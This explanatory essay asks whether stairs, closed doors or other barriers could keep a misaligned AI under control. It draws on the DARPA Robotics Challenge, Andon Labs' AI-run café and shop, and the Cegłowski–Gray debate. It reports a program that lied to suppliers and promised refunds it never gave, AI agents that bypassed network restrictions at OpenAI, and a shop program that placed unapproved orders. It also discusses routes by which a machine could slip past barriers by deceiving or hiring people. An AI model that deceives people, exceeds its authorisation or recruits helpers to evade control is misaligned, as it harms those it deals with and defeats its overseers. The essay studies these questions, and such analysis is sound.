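# Physical barriers and the control of AI: whether stairs or a closed door would stop a misaligned machine

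## What it means to control a machine, and what a barrier can do

AI control is the problem of ensuring that people can stop an AI system, or undo what it has done, when it acts against their wishes. Researchers and governments mostly discuss it in relation to systems more capable than today's. Many people outside the field think the problem is smaller than it sounds, because a machine with bad aims would still have to leave the room, and machines have trouble with stairs and doors. Others reply that a capable system would look for a way around these barriers, or for a person to act on its behalf.

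A robot vacuum cleaner can map the rooms around it, steer past socks and empty its own bin, but at a staircase ordinary models "stop cold at step one", according to Gadget Flow's *CES 2026*. The stairs keep the machine on its floor at any hour, and nobody has to notice it or decide anything about it.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems by giving them real tools and money, has put a program with an email account and a budget in charge of a café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) describes how it works. The program, called Mona, runs on Google's Gemini model and started with a little over $21,000. The company told it to run the café at a profit, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained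 permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and directs the baristas through the messaging service Slack. It is not especially good at the job. It ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, along with canned tomatoes that aren't used in any dish on the menu. By May less than $5,000 remained, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

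What would stop each of them? Ordinary obstacles give very different answers.

| Obstacle | Robot vacuum cleaner | Café program |
|---|---|---|
| A staircase or a closed door | Stops most models | No effect: the program is not in the building |
| A power cut on the premises | Stops it once the battery runs down | Closes the café, but the program can still send messages |
| Loss of the program's internet connection | Cleaning usually continues | Stops it |
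| A frozen bank account | No effect | Stops payments but not messages |
| Staff who refuse its requests | No effect | Stops the coffee but not the emails |

No row stops both. The stairs do all the work in one case and none in the other.

### The terms

An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues something its makers or users did not want, which it can do without malice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misalignment as a divergence between what a system does on its own and the objectives or limits that people intended for it. For example, a vacuum cleaner that its manufacturer scored on the dust it collected would be misaligned if it began tipping its bin onto the carpet to collect the same dust again. The café's napkin orders show a limit of ability rather than misalignment, since Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the ordering mistakes to the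 limited amount of text the model can take in at once, which makes old orders drop out of its view. An earlier Andon Labs trial with a vending business is closer to misalignment. According to Brooks, the program promised customers refunds that it never issued, and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage.

*Control* is people's ability to prevent, interrupt or reverse what a system does, whatever the system's aims. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. Recent authors who do define it emphasize timing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, require identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global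 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds, under interruptibility, that the system must be unable to tamper with the means of stopping it. An owner who can pick up the vacuum cleaner has control in all these senses. Andon Labs has control over a napkin order that it can still cancel, but not over a message that a barista has already read.

Chin and colleagues prefer to define control more widely, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In this sense, people could lose control of things they care about, such as their food supply, through disruption alone, even if no machine gained control of anything. The argument about stairs concerns the narrower question of whether people can stop the machine.

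*Oversight* means people, or tools they trust, watching what a system does and being able to step in. The owner who stays in the room while the vacuum cleaner runs is exercising oversight. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where Andon Labs has put another program, Luna, in charge, oversight is partial. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna repeatedly warned an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. But a post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, mentions orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that no person approved beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues also separate the technical means of stopping a system from the people who have the information, authority and time to decide whether to use it. A stop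 button in an office is therefore not enough if nobody is there to decide whether to press it.

A *barrier* is a physical or technical obstacle that blocks an action without anyone having to judge it. The staircase is one example. Luna's post mentions another, which is that the program cannot create accounts on certain discussion sites, even when it has permission. The main advantage of barriers is that they work when nobody is watching. But they cannot tell good actions from bad ones, and they don't stop actions that avoid them. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of a program that can read a database but not change it. The program can still cause harm if people act on what it writes, or if its output feeds another system with wider permissions. *Containment* means keeping all of a system's effects inside a chosen boundary, which is much harder than blocking one action. An *off switch*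 is any means by which people can stop a system, from a button to cutting its power.

Which barriers matter depends on a system's *effectors*, meaning anything through which it changes the world. The vacuum cleaner has wheels and brushes. According to Blooloop, Luna received a corporate credit card, a phone number, email and internet access, and a view through the shop's security cameras. The cameras only let the program see the shop, but the card, phone and email are effectors, just as an arm is. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes a similar distinction between a central system with some degree of intelligence and the peripheral systems through which it alters the world. Sotos counts words among the peripheral systems because they can alter the physical world, and cites Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped start the American Revolution.

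A *planner* is a system that compares sequences of actions by their expected results and chooses among them. A *route* is a sequence of steps, through machines or people, from a system's present situation to an outcome. The vacuum cleaner is a simple planner because it works out a path across the floor, but it can only drive, turn and brush, and no combination of those actions will get it up a flight of stairs. The café program can send messages, sign contracts and spend money, and a wholesaler's reply to one message can affect the next. Having more kinds of step available does not make a planner competent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a program can keep acting while its errors accumulate, as happened with the napkins.

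A *helper* is a person who does for a machine what it cannot do itself, whether the machine asks, pays, persuades or deceives them. The baristas are Mona's helpers. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its office. The model had an email tool for requesting physical labor, and Andon Labs employees came by to restock the fridge. Fortune (2026) observed that Andon Labs' businesses still involve human bodies even though they have no human decision-makers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers at the San Francisco shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so the program directs their work but is not their legal employer. The vacuum cleaner also has a helper, since in a two-storey house with one robot, somebody usually carries it to the upper floor.

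### Two claims about obstacles

The argument from stairs conflates two claims. The *narrow claim* is that current robots get stuck on ordinary obstacles. The *broad claim* is that an obstacle is enough to control any system.

The narrow claim is about particular machines at a particular date, and tests can settle it. Robots that fail at stairs and door handles in ordinary homes support it. The best evidence against it would be a robot that people can buy and that repeatedly handles unfamiliar stairs without an engineer present. Demonstrations are weaker evidence against it. In January 2026 the manufacturer Roborock showed a vacuum cleaner on legs, the Saros Rover, climbing a staircase and cleaning each step as it went; Ubergizmo (2026) noted that it had neither a release date nor a price. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *I just watched a robot vacuum actually climb stairs* reported a climb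 that took three minutes. These climbs don't show that a robot could handle the stairs in someone's home for a year, but anyone who relies on the narrow claim should expect to keep revising it.

The broad claim covers every system, so one clear counterexample would refute it. That would be a system that caused something its operators were trying to prevent, either by going around the barrier or by getting a person to remove it. Evidence for the claim is harder to collect. It would have to show that capable systems stayed behind a barrier even though they had something to gain on the other side and could message people, and that people reliably refused to help them.

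Neither claim proves or disproves the other. Mona cannot climb a step, yet it obtained electricity, permits and staff. And even if every robot on sale could climb stairs, a steel cage or the lack of a network connection might still contain a given system. Videos of robots moving nimbly or falling over are therefore little evidence for or against the broad claim.

The café and the San Francisco shop show that a program's effectors need not be limbs, so an obstacle to limbs may not stop the program. But the café is not enough to refute the broad claim, because no one was trying to keep either program from doing what it did. Andon Labs wanted the café to open and deliberately handed over the accounts, and it signed the lease for the San Francisco shop itself.

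One version of the broad claim is also hard to dispute. Sotos observes that an intelligence cannot affect human lives if it can neither communicate with the outside world nor manipulate it, however clever or ill-disposed it is. But a barrier would have to block every means the machine has of acting, including words, and a staircase blocks only one. Such a complete barrier would also prevent useful work, such as a café program ordering bread.

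### What hangs on the broad claim

If the broad claim held, a system's aims would matter little. A closed door would hold a misaligned system just as well as an aligned one, and most of the effort that goes into giving AI systems the right aims would be beside the point. Sienicki and Sienicki supply a notation that makes the reasoning easier to inspect. They write a score for the danger from a misaligned system acting on its own as

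*ρ* = *f*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*, *M*, *W*)

where *C* stands for capability, *A* for autonomy, *X* for access to the outside world, *P* for persistence over time, *S* for strategic competence, *M* for the divergence from intended aims and *W* for the weakness of the safeguards. They leave the function *f* open and put no numbers on it, so the score is a way of listing what matters and not a probability.

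In these terms, the broad claim is that a physical obstacle reduces *X* to zero, and that *M* then no longer matters. Sotos's observation supports the idea that a machine without access can do no harm. It is doubtful that a door removes all access, because access, as Sienicki and Sienicki use the word, includes software tools, messages, an organisation's routines and any person who acts on what the system writes, and a closed door doesn't block most of these.

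Refuting the broad claim would remove one reason for not worrying, which many people find sufficient by itself, but it would not show that catastrophe is likely. A system that gets past a door may do no harm at all. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence: that the system has harmful effects in the world, that those effects spread, that people fail to intervene, and that societies fail to recover.

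Between May and July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks through software tools) bypassed network restrictions during internal training and testing at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. No person directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. In September, a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

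A network restriction is a barrier, and this one failed, which is a problem for the broad claim. A defender can answer that it was a poor barrier, that software is easier to get past than a wall, and that somebody did stop the agents in the end. The strength of that answer depends on three questions of fact on which the two sides disagree: how well robots can now climb stairs and open doors; whether people will help a machine past a barrier when it asks, pays or deceives them; and whether people can always switch a machine off in time to make a difference.

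## The case that stairs and closed doors are enough

Several people who have argued in print that a door would stop a hostile machine had worked on robots themselves. Most were at least half joking, but their argument is reasonable for the machines they had in mind.

### Munroe's robots

Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, once worked on robots at NASA. In 2012 a reader asked him how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. In *Robot Apocalypse*, Munroe expected the uprising to end quickly because the robots "would all break down or get stuck against walls". He assumed that every existing machine turns on people, nobody invents anything new, and the machines attack blindly.

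In Munroe's scenario, experimental robots in laboratories would crash into the door and fall over. Any that could work a doorknob would still have to cross the rubber threshold, and hours later most would be in a nearby bathroom, attacking a paper towel dispenser they had mistaken for a person. The biggest robots are bolted to factory floors, so people need only step out of reach. Bomb-disposal robots mostly sit in storage. Munroe took armed drones more seriously, but he expected them to run out of fuel and missiles soon, and many would start out on the ground, bumping against hangar doors.

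Munroe estimated that about ten million cars are on the road in the United States at any moment. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour, or 100 billion hours. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives roughly 11 million cars, which he rounded to ten million. The people inside these cars would be in real danger, although they could fight back with the parking brake and a steering wheel that still had a mechanical link to the wheels. Parked cars would mostly hit trees and telephone poles. Munroe expected "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one", so he did not claim that obstacles would keep everyone safe.

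Munroe also made one large exception, for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but they act on information that computers carry and display, and "the computers talking to all those people can lie". Only some of the crews would ignore a false order. His remaining hope was that machines that wanted to survive would hold back, because nuclear explosions produce electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics.

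This exception contradicts Munroe's own assumption that the machine attacks blindly. Such a machine would not choose a message for its effect on the reader, but a false launch order works only by deceiving the officers into helping. Munroe doesn't consider the same deception at the hangar, where the drones are stuck only as long as nobody on the ground crew gets a false order to open the door.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

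Three years later, robots had to open real doors in public. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had set up its Robotics Challenge in response to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima in Japan, hoping to get robots that could work where people could not safely go. *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (Pellerin, 2015) describes the final round in Pomona, California, where 23 teams competed for $3.5 million. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks on onboard power, while the organisers deliberately degraded communications between the robot and its operators. The robot had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door and go through, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or clear debris, and climb stairs. Each team had two tries and kept its better result.

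Three robots completed every task. The winner, DRC-Hubo from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds, about six minutes less than the runner-up, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2015). Carnegie Mellon's own robot, CHIMP, came third. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) counts 19 teams that scored at least one point and ten that scored more than half the available points.

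More robots failed at the door than at any other task, according to Robohub. Some stood in front of it for most of the round, some fell while trying to open it, and others opened it but fell on the way through. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) reported that even DRC-Hubo stopped at the closed door for "long minutes" before turning the handle and pushing. The runner-up finished all eight tasks, then fell over while waving to the crowd. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, said at the event that anyone worried about a robot apocalypse "just needs to keep their doors closed".

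The best-known essay to draw this lesson, *In the event of robot apocalypse, just wait for a system crash* (Dalton, 2015), appeared within two weeks. Dalton concluded that "shutting your door seems to be very effective at keeping robots out". Scientific American's reprint, *System Crashes Will Forestall the Robot Apocalypse*, advised anyone chased by a two-legged robot to enter a room and close the door.

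Dalton got several facts wrong, always to the robots' disadvantage. The essay says the winner completed only eight of nine tasks, but the course had eight tasks and the winner completed them all. It describes the contest as one for two-legged robots, although DRC-Hubo could drop onto wheels at its knees and several of the other leading machines also had wheels or tracks. It also says that only three teams got out of the car, but at least five must have. Besides the three robots with perfect scores, Momaro and RoboSimian each scored seven points on the first day, Scientific American reported at the time, and neither attempted the stairs. They must therefore have completed every other task, including getting out of the car.

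The claim that "robots cannot open doors or climb stairs" was already false in June 2015, though most of the robots in the contest failed often and the best were slow.

### How much the people did

The most careful account is *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who competed in the challenge. They collected reports from many of the teams and compared them with the videos. They found that most of the humanoid robots fell and that no two-legged robot that fell got back up. Small differences from rehearsal caused trouble. KAIST had problems with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. No robot held the stair railing or steadied itself on the door frame. Atkeson and Babu's team used an Atlas robot built by Boston Dynamics, which ran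 for hours or at most days between hardware failures.

No robot worked alone. On most teams, an operator marked the valve or other target on the robot's camera images, then software planned the steps and kept the robot balanced, and the operator could correct it. The teams also knew in advance what kind of door handle to expect. A robot without a team would presumably have done worse, which supports the case that doors are enough. But the operators also caused many of the failures. On each of the top six teams, a major operator error led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task, and Atkeson and colleagues came to regard the operators as a bigger problem than the robots. The falls were therefore partly due to people working in a hurry over a bad connection, and not only to the robots' clumsiness.

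They also thought that "robots fall down" was a superficial lesson to take from the event. But they wrote that although roboticists had made many convincing videos, most robots performed poorly when somebody else controlled the test. This is the best reason to give the contest more weight than any demonstration. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, Rodney Brooks describes humanoid robots that appear to act alone on stage while about six people operate them out of sight, with the props, including staircases, placed to the millimetre.

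The same essay contains the best counterexample from the period. A week after the 2011 tsunami, Brooks's company iRobot sent six robots to Fukushima. The smaller model, the Packbot, opened access doors in the reactor buildings and went in to read dials and measure radiation. Sometimes two robots worked together so that one could relay the other's signal. Steep stairs stopped the Packbots, but the roboticist Satoshi Tadokoro later sent in machines to climb them. Operators gave the Packbots detailed instructions for each unusual door handle. So four years before the contest that made doors a well-known obstacle for robots, a door was already a much weaker barrier to a robot with a patient operator than to a robot by itself.

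### The breeze and the doorknob

*How to Survive a Robot Apocalypse* (Hernandez 2017), a Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business also carried, opens with a government-sponsored contest in which one robot after another failed to get through an unlocked door. One robot got a claw around the handle and opened the door, but a breeze kept blowing it shut before the robot could pass through. Erik Krotkov of the Toyota Research Institute, who had kept score for DARPA, told the newspaper that in a robot apocalypse "that's how you keep them out of your house". The contest was evidently DARPA's, so the anecdote repeats the 2015 evidence and should not count twice.

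Hernandez added newer cases. At OpenAI, a robot trying to pick up a wooden block rammed the table instead, and shifting sunlight confused another robot's cameras. A security robot in Washington went down a set of steps and landed in a fountain. Laboratories routinely used doors to keep robots from straying and invisible laser curtains to stop any robot that crossed them. But the same laboratories also had people watching. At Autodesk's laboratory in San Francisco, a welding robot began spewing hot metal as it moved between two jobs, and the researchers had to shut it down.

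Other versions of the argument rely on the robot breaking down or running out of power. Fortune (2018) quotes Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University, who advised people afraid of an android revolution to stand in a puddle, where the robot would electrocute itself, or to stand still for 40 minutes until its battery ran out. DRC-Hubo's winning run lasted 44 minutes. Dalton suggested waiting for the machine to crash, citing the computer scientist Jaron Lanier's view that computers had become far more powerful in 40 years but hardly more reliable.

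Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two researchers critical of companies' claims about AI, finished *Rebooting AI* in January 2019. According to a summary by getAbstract, a service that condenses books, they call the fear of a robot uprising pure fantasy because robots cannot turn doorknobs or climb stairs and their batteries need recharging. This was already wrong about doorknobs and stairs, since DRC-Hubo had managed both. But the doorknob illustrated a more general point. Marcus and Davis thought that the AI of the time had no real understanding of the world, so nobody could trust it in situations its programmers had not anticipated, such as meeting an unfamiliar door. If they were right, such a system would also be bad at scheming. This is a better reason for calm than the doorknob, but it depends on how well systems understand the world, which could improve without any physical practice with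 doors.

### Why doors are hard for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is that seeing, balancing and grasping evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve. People use the older skills without noticing, so they underestimate how much work those skills involve.

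Opening a door takes skills that people don't notice they are using. A robot has to find the handle, judge how it turns, grip it, push hard enough to move the door but not so hard that it knocks itself over, and shift its weight through the frame before the door swings back. Brooks tells a story from his colleague Patrick Winston, who as a boy had a pet raccoon so dexterous that it could usually open its cage unless someone had locked it tightly. No one would expect a raccoon to multiply 82 by 17, Dalton's example of a task that is hard for people but trivial for machines.

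Dalton named two mistakes that follow. People assume that a machine that does something hard for them must also be able to do what they find easy, which he called a cognitive bias. They also assume that because people can do many different things, a machine that can do one of them can do the rest, which he called a generality bias. Someone who sees a computer win at chess and imagines it chasing a person upstairs makes both mistakes.

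But the generality bias can also make people underestimate a machine. One that falls down the stairs may still be good at chess or at writing a convincing email. Moravec's paradox predicts machines that are good at abstract work and clumsy on their feet, so although it explains the falls in Pomona very well, it gives no grounds for thinking that a machine that falls over is incompetent at everything else.

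### The argument in premises

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows.

1. To attack people indoors, a robot has to reach them, which means getting past doors, thresholds and stairs.
2. Robots usually fail at these, even with trained operators helping them.
3. This will not change soon, because machines are worst at the physical skills that people find easiest.
4. A robot that does get through will soon stop, because it falls, crashes or runs out of power.
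5. Machines that cannot travel, such as factory arms and phones, are a danger only to people who stay near them.
6. So people who close the door or go upstairs are safe from robots.

This is a good argument about the robots of 2012 to 2019. Munroe admitted that moving cars and airborne drones are exceptions, but the contest, held under conditions the robots' makers did not control, supports the narrower claim about doors and stairs for robots of that period.

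The prediction that robots would stay bad at doors was the weakest part of the argument even at the time. At DARPA's trials in December 2013, robots had power cables, constant communication and half an hour for each task, and only three teams scored more than half of the points. Eighteen months later, ten teams did so on batteries and a degraded connection, with one hour for the whole course. Atkeson and colleagues expected dramatic improvement if DARPA held more such contests. Moravec's paradox identifies which skills come late but not how late, and robots have improved considerably since then.

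Someone who claims that an obstacle is enough to control any system could accept all this and propose stronger doors for more capable robots. A steel door with a good lock would restore the conclusion about robots. To cover every system, the argument also needs the premise that *a machine can do serious harm, or escape people's control, only by moving its own body to where the harm happens*, so that whatever stops the body stops the machine. Without that premise, the conclusion applies only to robots that walk or roll towards people, and not to a program like Mona, which has no body.

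None of these sources gives evidence for the extra premise, and Munroe's nuclear case contradicts it, since the machines there do the worst damage without moving. The contest in Pomona could not have tested the premise, because every robot had a team of people trying to get it through the door.

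## The case that intelligence gives little power without hands

A more ambitious argument for calm is that even a brilliant machine would gain little power from its intelligence. If intelligence can't move anything by itself, a machine without arms is harmless however well it thinks. That would supply the premise missing from the case for doors, that a machine must be physically present to do serious harm. The best-known advocate is Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who gave a talk in Zagreb in October 2016 and published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned in a book of the same name that a machine able to improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people and take over. Ten years later, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated one of Cegłowski's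 examples, about Stephen Hawking's cat.

Matthew Gray answered the talk point by point in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The institute (MIRI), based in California, has long warned of the danger Bostrom described.

### Two cats and some emus

Cegłowski asked how Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could think of ways to persuade it, and could even give up physics to study cats, but if the cat did not want to go there was "nothing Hawking can do about it". Cegłowski expected some listeners to object that choosing a disabled man was cheating. He answered that a new AI would be in the same position, because it would be on a server and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He added that a mind far more intelligent than a human's might be no better at thinking like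 a person than people are at thinking like cats.

Gray replied that in the modern economy a machine can act through an internet connection alone. Programs already traded shares. A more capable one could open an email account, write to subordinates, hire freelancers, make phone calls, rent computers and copy itself onto them. To get a cat into a carrier, it could pay somebody through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. Hawking could have done the same, or asked whoever was in the house. The example works only because Cegłowski leaves out everyone except Hawking and the cat. His discussion of the machine includes other people, who could act for it.

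Cegłowski considers the version of the argument with Einstein stronger because it covers a machine with a body. Einstein, unlike Hawking, could pick the cat up, but he would have to use force, his intellect would not help, and "the cat could do pretty well for itself". Gray replies that nobody needs force if they have time to train the cat with rewards. Gray also argues that people, unlike cats, cooperate and act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so someone with only a text or speech channel can persuade, hire or blackmail them.

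Gray is right about this difference, but it does not only favour the machine. Language makes people much easier to reach than cats, and it also lets them compare what they have been told. A cat resists without understanding what its owner wants, while a person who does understand can ask why, ring a supervisor, warn colleagues, or take the money and do nothing.

Cegłowski's last animal example involves an army rather than a lone genius. In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to fight emus and help struggling farmers. The birds scattered and avoided open battle, and in his telling they won. Gray answered that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Against mosquitoes, scientists have developed a gene that makes males father only sons, so a population eventually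 runs short of females.

The emus are weak evidence for either view. The army sent a handful of men with two machine guns and withdrew them for good within six weeks, so the birds outlasted only a fraction of what Australia could have done. The emus also survived without being able to control whether the soldiers came back, and people who survived a machine in the same way would not be in control of it.

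Gray's rule about repeated encounters favours the more intelligent side only if that side gets to keep trying. A rat cannot stop a rat-catcher from trying again after a failed first attempt, but people may be able to switch off a program if they notice its attempt in time.

### What it takes to hire a cat-catcher

The TaskRabbit reply assumes that the machine has money, an account in somebody's name and a helper who doesn't ask what the job is for. In 2017 these assumptions were guesses about the future. The café in Stockholm has since shown that a program can hire people, but Andon Labs supplied the money and wanted the program to hire them. A misaligned system would have to earn money, steal it or divert it from another use.

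A program that starts with no accounts would have trouble opening them. Banks require proof of identity, and Luna could not even sign up for some discussion sites. It is also harder for a program to copy itself than Gray suggests. The source code of a large modern model is small, but the model also includes an enormous file of learned numbers and runs only on expensive chips, which somebody has to pay for and maintain.

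A helper has little reason to question a request to catch a cat, but more reason to question a request to disconnect an alarm. Only experiments can show how many people would refuse the second request.

All this means that Gray's reply applies to fewer cases, but it doesn't refute the reply. A system sealed in a laboratory meets none of the conditions. But a purchasing program at an ordinary company may have money, accounts and colleagues willing to help from its first day, because the company installed it to buy things and write to people.

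Elsewhere in the talk, Cegłowski half concedes that a machine without hands could persuade people to use theirs for it. He jokes that a superintelligent machine might be as idle as a brilliant roommate of his, who did little except play World of Warcraft, and might use "its powers of hyperpersuasion to get us to bring it brownies".

His best argument is about castaways. Those in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* included a brilliant professor but still could not build a boat. He says that Intel's best chip designers, alone on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. On this view, intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defends a philosophical version. It defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argues that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its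 context, including other agents, language and technology, because an agent's performance generally does not survive a change of context.

Gray replied that a server farm would resemble villages of Einsteins who share every discovery immediately and start from everything humanity has written down. But on a desert island, those villages would still have no chip factory, whereas a machine with an internet connection can use everyone else's factories. Cegłowski's island example is therefore a good reason to be careful about what a system can reach, but it gives little reason to think that a connected system is weak.

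### Central and peripheral systems

Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, distinguishes between a central system, which does the thinking, and the peripheral systems it acts through. In Sotos's theory of risk, the danger lies in the peripherals. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs is a peripheral with no intelligence behind it. Snakes have tiny brains and kill about a hundred thousand people a year. Stalin was not superintelligent, but his brain was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, through which he killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos writes that he could not have done so in Switzerland.

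Sotos then calculates how much a superintelligence would add to the danger. Suppose that *N* people or machines are each able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has a probability *P* of doing it in any given year. Civilisation gets through one year with probability (1 − *P*)^*N*. The number of years *T* after which it has an even chance of having ended is then

*T* = ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*))

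If *N* is 3,000 and *P* is one in a million, *T* is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same *P* raises *N* by one and shortens *T* by 28 days. If *N* is 30,000, *T* is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that money and attention should go to the peripherals, since making them harder to misuse protects against dangerous people as well as dangerous machines.

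The arithmetic is correct, but the small numbers depend on the newcomer being no more dangerous than anyone else. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which is equivalent to adding about 50,000 people at one in a million each, but argues that 50,000 such people are more likely than such a machine, and likely to come sooner. That may be true, but adding this machine to the example with 3,000 people cuts *T* from 231 years to about 13, making it by far the largest danger in that example.

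The formula also assumes that everyone acts independently, but Sotos counts words as a peripheral, and a machine that can talk to the other 3,000 may change what they do. The effect of words also depends much more on who uses them than the effect of most peripherals does. A message works better if its writer understands the reader, whereas a missile does the same damage whoever fires it. So the intelligence of the central system, which Sotos wanted to treat as secondary, matters a great deal.

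Stalin is an awkward example for this argument because he controlled the security apparatus by giving orders. People who have no such apparatus can sometimes gain one by persuasion. Lenin was living in Zürich in March 1917. The German government let him cross its territory by train because it hoped he would take Russia out of the war, and by November he headed a government in Petrograd.

Most of Sotos's practical advice still holds. Words do physical harm only when somebody acts on them, and people can put safeguards on the most dangerous actions. The United States has spent decades trying to keep unauthorised people from starting a nuclear strike. That limits what one persuaded officer could do, though it helps less against the convincing false order that worried Munroe. Sotos adds that a brilliant plan may need things that don't exist yet, such as radio transmitters every thousand feet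 across the world. While somebody is making them, other people have time to interfere.

The advice is hardest to apply when a program acts through words. Sotos's own example of a badly guarded peripheral is the American telephone network, which carries 48 billion automated calls a year that nobody has managed to prevent. Companies that use a program to deal with customers can at best restrict whom it writes to and have someone read its messages.

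### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, developed the argument furthest in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability, roughly what a system can do, from power, "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that power is what matters when judging AI's effects, but they do not claim that power requires a body.

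Common definitions of intelligence blur the distinction between intelligence and power. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that the presidents of the United States, China and Russia would then be the most intelligent people alive. Patel notes that the definition would also make Stalin the most intelligent person in history. Using this definition to argue that a superintelligent machine would be powerful is circular.

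Sienicki and Sienicki divide effective power into cognitive capability, autonomy, access to resources, delegated authority and coordination with others, all within an environment of institutions and controls. A mediocre program that can make payments may therefore have more power than a brilliant one that only answers questions. They also warn that operators may expand a system's role over time, so its initial restrictions are incomplete evidence of what will restrain it later.

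Narayanan and Kapoor objected that intelligence is ill-defined and does not fit on a single scale. The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) with a mock proof that no machine can be larger than a human, since size is also ill-defined. It is debatable whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is.

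*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) also rejects a single scale of intelligence, but its conclusion is less reassuring. If intelligence consists of many abilities, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and those failures alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence. A robot's trouble with a doorknob would be an example.

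The jumbo jet comparison is a good answer about definitions, but it doesn't address the point about power. A jumbo jet is larger than a person but can't fly without fuel, a crew and a runway. The important question is whether people will provide the equivalent for AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, Kapoor argues that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power.

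Narayanan and Kapoor expect these choices to be slow where mistakes would do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project answered that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Both observations can be true, since a hospital may spend years approving software while its doctors consult a chatbot every day. The boldest users matter more for control than the average user, because a single careless owner can give a system a bank account.

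In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the group had mostly talked past them. They repeated that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a system cannot remove them by improving itself. A spending cap is one such limit, and so is a requirement for a second signature. The words "should be" matter because these limits last only as long as people keep them in place, and a system that can write to those people can send them a request for an exception.

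The two sides also disagree about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project saw no reason to treat the best human persuaders as the limit, since someone who knew only one village could not have predicted a persuader like Ronald Reagan. The disagreement matters less here than either side suggests, because a machine would not need to be more persuasive than an ordinary swindler to get a door opened. Such swindlers already find victims, and a person who catches a cat for money is acting in their own interest.

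### Physics and the pace of experiments

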